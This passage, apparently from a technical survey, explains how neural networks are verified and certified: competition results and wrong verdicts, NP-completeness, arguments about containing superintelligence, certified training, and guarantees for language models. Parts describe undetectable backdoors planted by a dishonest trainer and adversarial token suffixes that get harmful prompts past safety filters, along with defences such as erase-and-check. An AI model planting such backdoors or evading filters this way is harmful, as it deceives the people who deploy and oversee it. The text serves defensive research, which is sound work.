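If z can be either smaller or larger than c, both new ReLUs are undecided. The verifier then has more cases to consider, even though the function, the input set and the right answer are unchanged. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 77.7% of the problems in this benchmark, which mixes original and rewritten networks. The next best tool solved 35%.

Larger networks are still harder to verify when other things are equal. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained image classifiers with a method designed to make them certifiable, and ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. When each pixel value could change by up to 2/255, the verifier timed out on 6.6% of the images for the standard network and 14.3% for a wider one. The wider network was more accurate (85.4% against 83.5%), but the verifier certified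 a correct label for fewer images (60.3% against 66.0%).

At 8/255 the allowed changes are four times as large as at 2/255, but the verifier timed out on only 1.3% of the images. Kaulen had trained separate networks for these larger changes, and they were much easier to verify but also much less accurate, at about 57%. How a network was trained can matter more than its size or the size of the allowed changes.

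### The memory bottleneck

Verifying a large network can also take more memory than the hardware has. α,β-CROWN normally keeps the weights and the matrices of its backward pass on a single GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that one layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone. In June 2026 they described two ways to split this data across several GPUs, both of which developers already use to train large models.

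The first method, tensor parallelism, gives each GPU a part of every matrix. For a network with the layer just described, peak memory was 13.5 gigabytes on each of two GPUs, compared with 26.8 on a single GPU. But because this method relies on intervals, it made the bounds of deeper networks too loose to be useful.

The second, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the stored weights. Just before the verifier processes a layer, each GPU assembles the full weight matrix from the parts, and discards it immediately afterwards. The arithmetic does not change, so the bounds are identical to the last bit. The saving is smaller, however. For a network with d layers of width h, on P GPUs, the peak is roughly

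h²(d/P + 1 + C)

numbers, where C is the number of backward-pass matrices that the verifier must hold at once. On one GPU it would be h²(d + C). More GPUs shrink only the first term. In practice, two GPUs reduced the peak by 34–39% on wide networks, somewhat more than this rough formula predicts, and the memory in use before the computation starts fell by 80–90%.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin combined the second method with branch and bound and proved a property of the larger CIFAR-100 network. They found that the adjustable slopes α of the ReLUs' lower lines, rather than the weights, took up most of the memory in branch and bound. α-CROWN can use a different set of slopes for each quantity it bounds, and a verifier that handles thousands of cases at once needs a set for every case. Spreading the weights over more GPUs doesn't reduce the memory the slopes need, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude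 that future work should divide the slopes among them. Even then, the extra memory would let a verifier process more cases at a time but would not reduce the number of cases.

### Can the verdicts be trusted?

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A claim that a property holds usually comes without comparable evidence, and the organisers do not know the right answer for most problems. They count such a claim as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample, so they miss false claims that no tool refutes.

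In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues discovered inputs that broke a property on the computer that found them but not on the one that checked them, which made it unclear what counts as a valid counterexample. The cause was rounding, which can change which class scores highest when two have almost the same score. The 32-bit numbers that GPUs commonly use have about seven significant digits, so a score between 8 and 16 can change only in steps of about a millionth.

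The organisers responded with two rankings. One accepted a counterexample only if it broke the property exactly on their own computer, and the other allowed it to miss by up to a millionth. The strict ranking had 62 wrong answers on the regular benchmarks, and the tolerant one had 495. Most of them (55 and 437) came from SobolBox, which samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs, and reports that the property holds if the outputs it finds stay within the limits. Its developer describes such verdicts as unsound.

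The other wrong answers came from tools that are supposed to prove what they report. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29. They must have contradicted each other on at least 19 problems, but the strict ranking gave points to both and put NNV first. The tolerant ranking gave NNV 19 penalties and a score of zero. NNV's wrong answers may have come from a method it includes for larger networks, which offers only probabilistic guarantees. In 2026, NNV reported 93 proofs on this benchmark and received no penalties.

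Tolerance can make a checker accept a false counterexample. Suppose a property requires an output to stay above 0, and the output's lowest value is 0.0000005. The property holds, but a checker that allows errors of up to a millionth would accept the lowest point as a counterexample. Some of the 495 answers may therefore have been correct.

Ladner and colleagues tried to resolve this in 2026. A counterexample now has to lie exactly within the permitted input set, and the organisers compute its output with a fixed version of the software on an ordinary processor. If the output violates the property, every tool that claimed a proof is penalised. If it falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the tools that claimed a proof are not penalised. This rule makes borderline verdicts reproducible, but they can still be wrong because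 the reference computation also rounds its numbers.

Problems with known answers provide a better test of soundness. The α,β-CROWN team built SoundnessBench, whose networks have counterexamples that standard attacks struggle to find. In 2025 all 50 of its problems had a counterexample, so any claimed proof was wrong. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample for every problem. NeuralSAT found them for 30 problems and claimed proofs for 12 of the others, while CORA found none and claimed 18 proofs. The strict ranking still gave both tools points for these false proofs. Because the winning team built the benchmark, the comparison between tools should be treated with caution, but this doesn't cast doubt on the errors.

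Five of the 13 tools, including PyRAT and Vibecheck, gave no wrong answers on the regular benchmarks in 2026. α,β-CROWN gave one and NeuralSAT gave 94. Agate, an early prototype, gave 955 because a late bug corrupted the counterexamples it submitted. These results suggest that the leading verifiers are reliable on ordinary problems, but they are weaker evidence of reliability on networks designed to deceive a verifier, such as those of Szász and colleagues.

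One partial remedy is for a verifier to include rounding errors in its bounds, as PyRAT does, but this works only on CPUs, and the fastest tools depend on GPUs. Another is for the verifier to produce a proof that a simpler program checks, as Marabou does for some of its features. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require such proofs from every competitor.

### Verification is NP-complete

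Better software and hardware have made many problems feasible, but computational complexity limits what any verifier can achieve. The *Reluplex* paper proved that finding a counterexample for a ReLU network is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions are easy to check, and a fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

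The proof translates an NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", where every variable is true or false. The task is to find values that make all the clauses true. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false.

The network first has to recognise inputs that lie strictly between 0 and 1, which have no logical meaning. It does this by computing

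x − ReLU(2x − 1)

for each variable. If x is at most ½, the ReLU returns 0 and the result is x. If x is larger, the result is x − (2x − 1) = 1 − x. On the interval from 0 to 1, the result is therefore zero only at the two ends and positive everywhere else.

The clause "a or b or not c" becomes

1 − ReLU(c − a − b).

The clause is false only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1. Then the ReLU receives 1 and the expression is 0. For any other combination of zeros and ones, c − a − b is at most 0, so the ReLU returns 0 and the expression is 1. Other clauses work the same way. For example, the ReLU receives 1 − a − b − c for the clause "a or b or c".

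The network has two outputs. The first, s, adds up the values of all m clauses, and the second, t, adds up the expressions x − ReLU(2x − 1) for all the variables. Now take the property

"if t = 0, then s < m".

A counterexample has t = 0, so every input is exactly 0 or 1, and s = m, so every clause is true. It is therefore a solution of the formula, and every solution is also a counterexample. A verifier that could quickly settle this property for every such network could therefore quickly solve 3-SAT. The network needs only one hidden layer, so verification is hard even for shallow networks.

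Under the usual assumption that P ≠ NP, this rules out a verifier that is sound, complete and fast on every network.

The theorem does not imply that any particular network is hard to verify. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester turned 100 random 3-SAT formulas, with up to 100 variables, into networks for the competition. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ combinations of truth values. In 2025, three verifiers still solved all 100 problems within the time limits, while PyRAT solved 59 and NNV solved 18. Trained networks do not usually encode logical puzzles, and developers can choose a training method that makes them easier to verify.

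### What Rice's theorem does and does not forbid

Computability theory has a stronger-sounding result, that no procedure can determine for every program whether it eventually stops. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice derived from this that no procedure can determine for every program whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca and colleagues apply the halting problem to AI safety. Suppose a checker could tell for every program whether it will ever do something unsafe. For any program Q that does nothing unsafe itself, we could write a new program that runs Q and then performs an unsafe action. The new program is unsafe if and only if Q stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. They argue that a superintelligent system would be general enough to run any program,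 so nobody could guarantee that it is safe.

Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge disputed this conclusion in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They accepted the mathematics but pointed out that Rice's theorem concerns a single procedure that works for all programs, while engineers need to prove something about one particular program. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers have also verified complicated software, including an operating system.

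The theorem does not make verifying a fixed feed-forward network undecidable, because such a network performs a known number of steps and stops. Its ReLUs have only finitely many combinations of states, so a computer can settle an ordinary property by solving a linear problem for each combination. This may take longer than the age of the universe, but that is a problem of running time, which NP-completeness describes.

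Undecidability can return when the computation has no length limit. A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and feeds its own state back into the next step. Bollig shows that the emptiness problem for such networks, which asks whether a network accepts at least one sequence, is undecidable. If the specification limits sequence length, a verifier can write out all the steps as one large feed-forward network, and the problem becomes decidable.

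Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply, which is why they assumed that the system might run arbitrary programs as parts of itself. CSER answers that developers could build a highly capable system that does not run arbitrary programs, because the tasks people care about are not arbitrary either. This answer is weaker now that AI agents routinely write and run their own code. Even so, a guarantee does not require judging every program correctly. A gatekeeper could run only programs that come with a valid safety proof. This is consistent with Rice's theorem, because the gatekeeper would reject some safe programs, just as an incomplete verifier returns "unknown" for some true properties.

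Programmers can also write software that is easy to verify, for example by limiting every loop to a fixed number of repetitions. Neural networks usually lack this advantage because training optimizes their weights for performance. CSER adds that a system can be predictable in principle and still have consequences that nobody foresees in practice.

### Networks that someone else has trained

The networks discussed so far are hard to verify by accident or because they encode a puzzle. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies a dishonest company that a customer pays to train a classifier. The company delivers a classifier that performs well in tests, but it keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any input to get the answer it wants.

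One of their constructions uses digital signatures, which are codes attached to messages. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check one. The company adds a component that looks for a valid signature hidden in small details of the input and changes the classifier's answer if it finds one. A customer who can only submit inputs and observe outputs has no practical way to find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, because that would require forging a signature. Someone who examines the weights, however, might notice the extra component.

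Another construction hides the backdoor even from a customer who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to particular kinds of model, including networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs whose weights are random. The company instead draws these weights from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret direction. To tell the two distributions apart, the customer would have to solve a statistical problem that researchers believe is intractable. For the ReLU networks, the problem is to detect a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables. For a similar kind of model, it is related to the lattice problems that some modern encryption relies on. A fast algorithm for these problems would make the backdoors detectable.

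A sound verifier never certifies a backdoored network as robust to changes as large as those the backdoor needs, because the backdoor creates counterexamples close to ordinary inputs. If a fast, sound verifier often certified clean networks of this kind as robust to such changes, its results would distinguish them from backdoored ones. This contradicts the assumption that no fast method can tell them apart. Any fast, sound verifier must therefore return "unknown" for nearly all of the clean networks too.

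The full-access construction covers only simple models, so it does not show that every deep network could hide a backdoor from a customer who inspects its weights. A customer could insist on supplying the random numbers and check that the company used them. This would stop the company from drawing them from an altered distribution, but it would not prove that the network is robust. For that, the customer would do better to demand a network trained to make its robustness easier to prove.

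## Can a network be trained so that it is easy to certify?

Ordinary training optimises only a network's answers on the training examples, and the resulting weights can be very hard to analyse. A developer who wants a certificate can modify the training objective, limit how quickly the network's outputs change with its input, or take a majority vote over the network's answers on many noisy copies of the input. All three methods tend to reduce accuracy.

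Researchers measure the trade-off with two numbers. Ordinary accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it labels correctly and for which a proof rules out any change of label within the permitted distance. The usual test is CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as frogs and aeroplanes.

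### Training on the worst case

Training minimises a loss, a number that grows as the network favours wrong answers. With two classes, a common loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where the margin m is the score of the right class minus the score of the other. A robust network should have a low loss even at the worst permitted input, so the ideal objective is

min over θ of the average of max over x′ of loss(f(x′), y),

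where θ stands for the weights, y is the right label of a training image x, and x′ ranges over all inputs within ε of x.

Finding the worst x′ exactly is as hard as verification, so training relies on estimates. Adversarial training attacks the network and uses the worst input it finds, though a worse one may exist. Certified training uses a proved lower bound on the margin, usually computed with intervals. Suppose the margin is 2 on the original image, an attack reduces it to 0.5, and the interval bound guarantees only that it stays above −3. The corresponding losses are 0.13, 0.47 and 3.05. The true worst-case loss lies between 0.47 and 3.05.

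Adversarial training produces networks that resist attacks but are hard to certify. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier this way to resist changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel value. It labelled 88.7% of the test images correctly and kept the right label on 72.4% under a standard set of attacks. But the verifier α,β-CROWN could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

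Interval training pushes the weights towards values that give tight interval bounds. The small network from the earlier examples, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), never exceeds 2 on its square of inputs, but intervals only give a bound of 4. The network 2·ReLU(x₁) has the same maximum, and its interval bound is exactly 2. An objective that penalises the interval bound therefore favours 2·ReLU(x₁). But this network ignores x₂, so at (0, 1) it returns 0, while the original returns 1. If the right answer depends on x₂, choosing the network with the tighter bound reduces accuracy.

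Training with tighter bounds, such as CROWN's, has consistently given worse results than training with interval bounds. Melis and colleagues cite two explanations from earlier research. One is that tighter bounds make the objective discontinuous and hard to optimise. In CROWN, for example, the lower line of an undecided ReLU usually has slope 0 or 1, depending on whether l or u is further from zero. A tiny change to a weight can switch the slope and make the bound jump, whereas interval limits change smoothly. The other explanation is that only interval training produces networks whose bounds lose little precision from layer to layer. After interval training, the developer can still certify the network with a more precise verifier.

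Training on intervals alone sacrifices a lot of accuracy, so newer methods mix in an adversarial loss. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises

α·(interval loss) + (1 − α)·(adversarial loss).

With α = 0.01, the losses in the example above combine to 0.50. This combined loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but the certificate doesn't depend on it, because a sound verifier checks the network after training. Another method, SABR, computes intervals only over a small box around the input that the attack found.

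Melis and colleagues replaced the adversarial loss with one that trains the network to give an attacked image the same probabilities that an adversarially trained "teacher" gives the original. The interval loss keeps the network verifiable. At 2/255 it labelled 79.2% of images correctly, resisted the attacks on 68.4% and was certified robust on 65.1%. Its ordinary accuracy was about nine points lower than its teacher's and its accuracy under attack about four points lower, but nearly all of its apparent robustness is now provable. At 8/255 ordinary accuracy fell more, from 73.6% to 53.7%, and certified accuracy reached only 35.8%.

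*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) used a similar method in which the new network imitates the teacher's internal values. At 2/255, the method preserved more ordinary accuracy (81.6%), with a certified accuracy of 64.4%.

Some of the reported progress comes from better tuning. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, gave old and new methods 300 training runs each. At 2/255 the newer methods were clearly better. SABR reached 82.0% ordinary and 64.1% certified accuracy, against 69.2% and 56.0% for plain interval training. At 8/255, however, plain interval training, which dates from 2018, still reached 35.4% certified accuracy, less than half a percentage point below the result of Melis and colleagues.

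Kaulen and colleagues also found that published figures are too optimistic, because researchers commonly choose training settings using results on the test images. When they chose the settings using separate images, the results were worse.

### Limiting how fast outputs can change

A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. If L is known, a classifier needs no separate verifier. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the radius within which the label cannot change as

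R = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2·L).

This formula is for Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The √2 comes from the worst case. If the list of scores moves by a distance d, the gap shrinks most when the top score falls by d/√2 and the runner-up rises by the same amount, which reduces the gap by √2·d. With L = 1 and scores of 3 and 2, R is 0.71. The network computes both scores anyway, so the certificate adds almost no computation.

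The network's Lipschitz constant L is hard to determine and to keep small. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper bound on L. A ReLU has constant 1, and the constant of a layer of weighted sums is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. In an ordinary network the product is usually far larger than L, because the layers rarely all stretch the same direction the most.

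The product is exact if every layer stretches all directions equally. In the earlier chain, each layer replaces two numbers by their sum and difference, which stretches every vector by √2. The product for ten layers is therefore (√2)¹⁰ = 32, which is the true factor, whereas intervals gave 1,024. Dividing the weights by √2 makes each layer's matrix orthogonal, meaning that it preserves lengths. Most networks with L = 1 use orthogonal or nearly orthogonal matrices.

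Gradient descent normally destroys orthogonality. Developers can add a penalty for departing from it, but then the matrices are only approximately orthogonal and L can exceed 1. They can instead compute each weight matrix from a matrix θ of unrestricted numbers, using a formula whose result is always orthogonal. One such formula is exp(θ − θᵀ), where θᵀ is θ with rows and columns exchanged. For a two-by-two matrix, it always gives a rotation.

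Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, instead restrict every training step to orthogonal matrices. Because the steps are small, a short formula approximates them well, and the algorithm removes the accumulated error once per pass through the data. This requires little enough computation to train networks with one to two billion parameters.

The training objective must reward a large gap as well as a small L, because a network with a small L could still give all classes nearly equal scores. A large gap is not enough on its own either. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network had a gap of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image, but the gap vanished within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image.

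The method also depends on never underestimating L. A popular algorithm for computing the stretch factor of a matrix approaches it from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. Transformers are harder to certify this way because their attention layers multiply numbers that all depend on the input, so no finite L holds for every input. Researchers have designed substitutes for attention, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of other image classifiers.

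### Taking a vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, including one whose weights are secret. It runs the classifier on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and returns the most frequent answer. By contrast, *Position* (2025) points out that until recently, methods based on bounds could handle only a narrow range of architectures.

In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that the majority answer cannot change within the Euclidean distance

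R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, pA is the probability that the classifier gives the most frequent answer A on a noisy copy, and pB is the probability of the runner-up B. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01,

R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16.

The worst case is a classifier that answers A on one side of a flat boundary and B on the other. If noise carries 1% of the copies across, the boundary must be 2.326 standard deviations away, a distance of 1.16. Moving the input that far puts it on the boundary, where the vote is tied. No other boundary with the same probabilities lets a shorter move overturn the vote.

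The formula is exact, but nobody can compute pA exactly for a realistic network, because it is an average over infinitely many noise patterns. The certifier estimates it from a sample, which might be unrepresentative. If 688 copies all receive the answer A, pA is at least 0.99 with 99.9% confidence, and the certificate holds with the same confidence. The number of copies needed grows quickly with the radius. With the same noise and confidence, the radius is 1.60 if 10,000 copies all receive the answer A, and 1.91 if 100,000 do.

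Hu and colleagues report that smoothing methods usually keep the rate of false certificates below 0.1%, and that certifying one image takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs. Most evaluations therefore cover at most 1,000 images. More noise permits a larger radius but also hides details the classifier needs, so some researchers first clean the noisy copies with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise.

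### What certification costs

The table lists strong results from 2026 and results for SortNet, an older architecture with L = 1 designed for changes to every pixel value at once. All the certificates in the table are independent of sampling. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Images | Permitted change | Source or network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
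|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 per value | Melis and colleagues | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 per value | SABR, tuned by Kaulen and colleagues | 82.0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | Melis and colleagues | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | SortNet | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean distance 36/255 | Hu and colleagues, with generated training images | 92.7% | 81.7% |
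| ImageNet, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels | 1/255 per value | De Palma | 28.6% | 14.1% |
| ImageNet | Euclidean distance 36/255 | Hu and colleagues | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | Euclidean distance 1 | Hu and colleagues | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At 2/255, the standard network that Kaulen trained for the 2026 competition did slightly better on both measures.

Good classifiers trained only for accuracy label more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Certification therefore lowers accuracy by well over ten percentage points at 2/255 and about forty at 8/255. The loss is much smaller for a Euclidean distance of 36/255, but that requirement is different and often weaker. It lets a single pixel value change by 36 of its 255 steps, but if all 3,072 values change equally, each can change by only about 0.65 steps. The 2/255 limit lets every value change by two steps at once.

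### Is the cost inherent?

Some of the loss in accuracy can come from the task itself. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and belong to class A, except for those between 0.45 and 0.55, which belong to class B. A perfect classifier exists, but if inputs may move by 0.1, it cannot be certified for any input between 0.35 and 0.65, so its certified accuracy is 70%. A classifier that always answers A has both a certified and an ordinary accuracy of 90%. No training method can avoid this trade-off between ordinary and certified accuracy. Similar limits apply when the classes overlap. If 40% of people see a dog in a blurred picture and 60% see a cat, even the best classifier will disagree with 40% of them. This unavoidable share of errors is called the Bayes error, and requiring the label to stay constant over a neighbourhood can only increase it.

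If the classes are far enough apart, however, the task imposes no cost at all. Suppose that every example of class A is at least 2r from every example of class B, and take the score

F(x) = (distance from x to class B − distance from x to class A)/2.

This function has Lipschitz constant 1. It is at least r on every example of A and at most −r on every example of B, so it labels them all correctly with a certified radius of r. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that networks with L = 1 and a suitable architecture can approximate any such function as closely as desired.

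Interval arithmetic also has limits. For example, it cannot tightly bound a network with one layer of ReLUs that computes |x| for x between −1 and 1. As x increases, each ReLU's contribution to the output only rises or only falls, and interval arithmetic adds up the sizes of these changes without letting any cancel. Since |x| falls by 1 and then rises by 1, the computed interval must be at least 2 wide, although |x| stays between 0 and 1. Another layer can fix this, because 1 − ReLU(1 − |x|) equals |x| on this range and interval arithmetic bounds it exactly between 0 and 1.

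This trick works for one range of inputs, but certifying a classifier requires tight bounds around every image. In 2020 Maximilian Baader, Matthew Mirman and Martin Vechev proved that a suitable ReLU network can approximate any continuous function with nearly exact interval bounds on every box of inputs. Their theorem does not guarantee that training will produce such a network or that it will be small enough to use.

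The evidence from CIFAR-10 suggests that much of the accuracy now lost in making networks certifiable could be recovered. De Palma suspects from SortNet's lead at 8/255 that ReLU networks have a fundamental limitation at that radius, which other architectures might avoid. Brau and colleagues report that the best adversarially trained network classifies 74% of the images correctly under attack, nearly twice the best certified accuracy at 8/255. Stronger attacks may lower that figure, but it would be hard to explain if the images themselves prevented robust classification. Brau and colleagues also cite an estimate that doubling the training set adds about five percentage points of certified accuracy, although each doubling requires more new data than the last.

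### What the certificates cover

Like any proof of local robustness, a certificate can hold for an image that the network has labelled wrongly. The certified accuracies above exclude such images only because the correct labels of the test images are known. A new photograph can also be certified, but the certificate doesn't show whether the network's label is correct.

The permitted changes are also narrow. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but at a sharp edge it can turn a black pixel white, a change of 255/255. A certificate for changes of up to 8/255 does not cover such a shift, and it usually does not cover a small rotation, fog or a different camera angle. These changes need their own specifications, and so does text, where researchers may count edited characters or words.

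## What can be guaranteed about a large language model?

The certificates for image classifiers cover small changes to a list of numbers. A language model takes tokens as input, which are words or word fragments, and one token can't be changed into another by a series of tiny adjustments. The number of edits is also a poor measure of how much a prompt's meaning has changed. Changing "safe" to "unsafe" in a medical question adds two letters and reverses the meaning, while a paraphrase can replace every word and preserve it.

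The output is also harder to analyse. A language model picks each token at random according to the probabilities it computes, appends it to the text and repeats the process. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁸⁰ possible responses of 16 tokens. The same prompt can lead to a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next, so a guarantee usually has to bound the probability of a bad response.

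Size is another obstacle. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, has 70 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as VGG-16. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) add in *Lumos* that methods for analysing the weights lose too much precision on such models, and that companies often keep the weights secret.

The most serious difficulty is that "harmless" has no agreed formal definition. Bollig describes the same problem for pictures of dogs. Researchers instead use an oracle, a program that labels each response as acceptable or not. The oracle may be a list of forbidden words, a code scanner or another neural network. Any proof is only about the oracle's labels. A list of forbidden words flags a warning that mentions one of them and misses a harmful answer that uses a synonym. Some tasks allow a better specification. If a model writes a program, for example, a proof assistant can check a proof that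 the program is correct.

### Bounding a small transformer

Verifiers can extend bound propagation to transformers, but attention layers are awkward. For every token, such a layer computes three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To find out how much one token should draw on another, it multiplies the first token's query by the second's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. Softmax then turns the resulting scores s₁, s₂, … into proportions:

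pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …).

Scores of 2 and 1, for instance, become 0.73 and 0.27. Finally, the layer averages the value vectors in these proportions.

Because both factors of each product depend on the input, the verifier needs linear bounds for xy. If x and y both lie between −1 and 1, then (1 + x)(1 − y) can't be negative, and multiplying it out gives

xy ≤ x − y + 1.

By symmetry, xy ≤ y − x + 1 also holds. Each bound is tighter in a different corner of the square. At x = −1 and y = 1, where the product is −1, the first bound gives −1 and the second gives 3.

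A verifier from 2020 always used the first kind of bound. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) showed how to mix the two kinds. If a and b are the two bounds, any mixture (1 − α)a + αb with α between 0 and 1 is sound. The smaller bound equals a − ReLU(a − b), so choosing a mixture amounts to choosing the slope α of the ReLU's lower line, which verifiers can already optimise. For softmax, the verifier bounds the exponentials and the division by straight lines, which leaves another product.

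Liu and colleagues tested this on ten transformers that classify reviews as positive or negative. Eight had one to six layers, and the other two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. In each of 1,400 tasks, the verifier looked for the largest distance one word's vector could move without changing the classification. The new bounds hardly helped with one layer, but they increased the certified distance by a factor of up to 3.6 with six layers and up to about 2.7 for TinyBERT. The average verification time for the six-layer film-review model rose from 11 seconds to 16 minutes.

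### From vectors back to sentences

These proofs cover every vector within the certified distance of a word's embedding, the vector that represents the word inside the model. But users type words, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the region around an embedding may contain few meaningful ones. A certificate can therefore be correct and still cover hardly any realistic changes to the sentence.

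The same gap exists at the level of whole sentences in safeNLP, a set of 1,080 small sentence-classifier problems. α,β-CROWN solved all of them in the 2025 competition that Kaulen and colleagues describe. Another model first turns each sentence into an embedding of 30 numbers, which the classifier labels. The verifier analyses only the classifier and tries to prove that its label stays the same throughout a box of embeddings.

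A box in embedding space contains infinitely many points, but only finitely many of them are embeddings of sentences of any given length. A proof can therefore fail because of a point that no sentence produces. A sentence with the same meaning as the original can also have an embedding outside the box. Researchers can make the certificate more relevant by shaping the box around the embeddings of known variants of a sentence, but it still doesn't cover variants whose embeddings fall outside the box.

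### Checking edited versions of a prompt

Some attackers add a string of odd tokens to a harmful request so that a safety filter no longer flags it. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* presents a defence called erase-and-check, which runs the filter on the prompt and on shortened versions with up to d tokens removed, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker adds at most d tokens to a request that the filter would have flagged, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the defence is certain to reject the prompt.

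If the attacker can add tokens only at the end of a prompt, guarding against up to 20 of them takes 21 checks. Guarding against up to three tokens added anywhere in a 100-token prompt takes 166,751. The guarantee covers every such addition and does not depend on the language model behind the filter. But it does not cover a reworded request, or one that the filter would have missed without the added tokens. Each extra check also gives the filter another chance to reject a harmless prompt.

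Randomised smoothing can certify that a model's answer stays the same under some rewording, and Wang, Jin and colleagues use it in *CluCERT* for the replacement of words by synonyms. As *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) points out, such a guarantee applies to the smoothed model, not the original, and smoothing makes each answer take orders of magnitude more computation.

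### A bound that holds for every prompt

A company that runs a health chatbot may want to be sure that nobody can make it help with tax fraud, whatever they type. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, obtain a guarantee of this kind by adding a second, much smaller model. They train this "guide" from scratch on text about the permitted topic only. The system then works as follows:

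1. The main model proposes a response y to the prompt x, with probability L(y|x).
2. The guide computes its own probability G(y) for the response, without seeing the prompt.
3. The system returns y only if L(y|x) ≤ 2ᵏᴺ·G(y), where N is the number of tokens in y and the developer chooses k.
4. Otherwise it tries again, and after T failed attempts it declines to answer.

In a single attempt, the system returns y with probability L(y|x) if y passes the test, and with probability 0 if it doesn't. Either way, the probability is at most 2ᵏᴺ·G(y). With T attempts it is at most

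T·2ᵏᴺ·G(y).

The bound does not depend on the prompt, so no prompt can raise it. For k = 3, one attempt and a ten-token response, the bound is about 0.11 if the guide gives each token a probability of 1/10, as it might for a medical answer, and about 10⁻¹¹ if it gives each token 1/100.

For medical questions, Emde and colleagues combined Llama-3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, with a 184-million-parameter guide. When they set k so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic responses, the bound was below 10⁻¹⁰ for 95% of the off-topic responses they tested. When they required a bound of at most 10⁻⁵ for every off-topic response in their test set, the score on a medical benchmark fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. A limit of 10⁻¹⁰ reduced it to 47.7%.

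Each bound applies to only one exact response. Someone who wants help with tax fraud would accept any of an enormous number of wordings, and the bounds for all of them may add up to more than 1. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that computing this sum is infeasible. The guide also can't check whether an answer suits the question. In their example, a tax chatbot could properly answer "Once a year" when asked how often a tax report is due, but it might also give that answer to someone who asks how often to shower. The method can keep a medical chatbot on topic, but it does not make the chatbot's advice correct.

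### Exploring the responses to one prompt

For a fixed prompt, the possible responses form a tree that branches at every token. The probability of a response is the product of the token probabilities along its path. A verifier can explore part of the tree and add up the probabilities of the acceptable and unacceptable responses it finds. Suppose the acceptable ones total 0.70 and the unacceptable ones 0.12, leaving 0.18 unexplored. The probability of an acceptable response is then certain to lie between 0.70 and 0.88, whereas random sampling would give only an estimate.

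In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) built such a verifier, which always explores the most probable unresolved sequence next. They prove that no other order can resolve all sequences above a given probability with fewer runs of the model.

Five open models were tested on three properties: the response reveals none of 3,294 leaked email addresses, a code scanner finds no known insecure pattern in it, and a classifier does not rate it as toxic. Each property was tested with 300 prompts, combining ordinary benchmark requests with hostile instructions. A prompt counts as risky if the verifier proves that more than 10% of the model's responses to it break the property, and as safe if it proves that at least 90% satisfy it.

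| Model | Toxicity: risky / safe / undecided | Insecure code: risky / safe / undecided |
|---|---|---|
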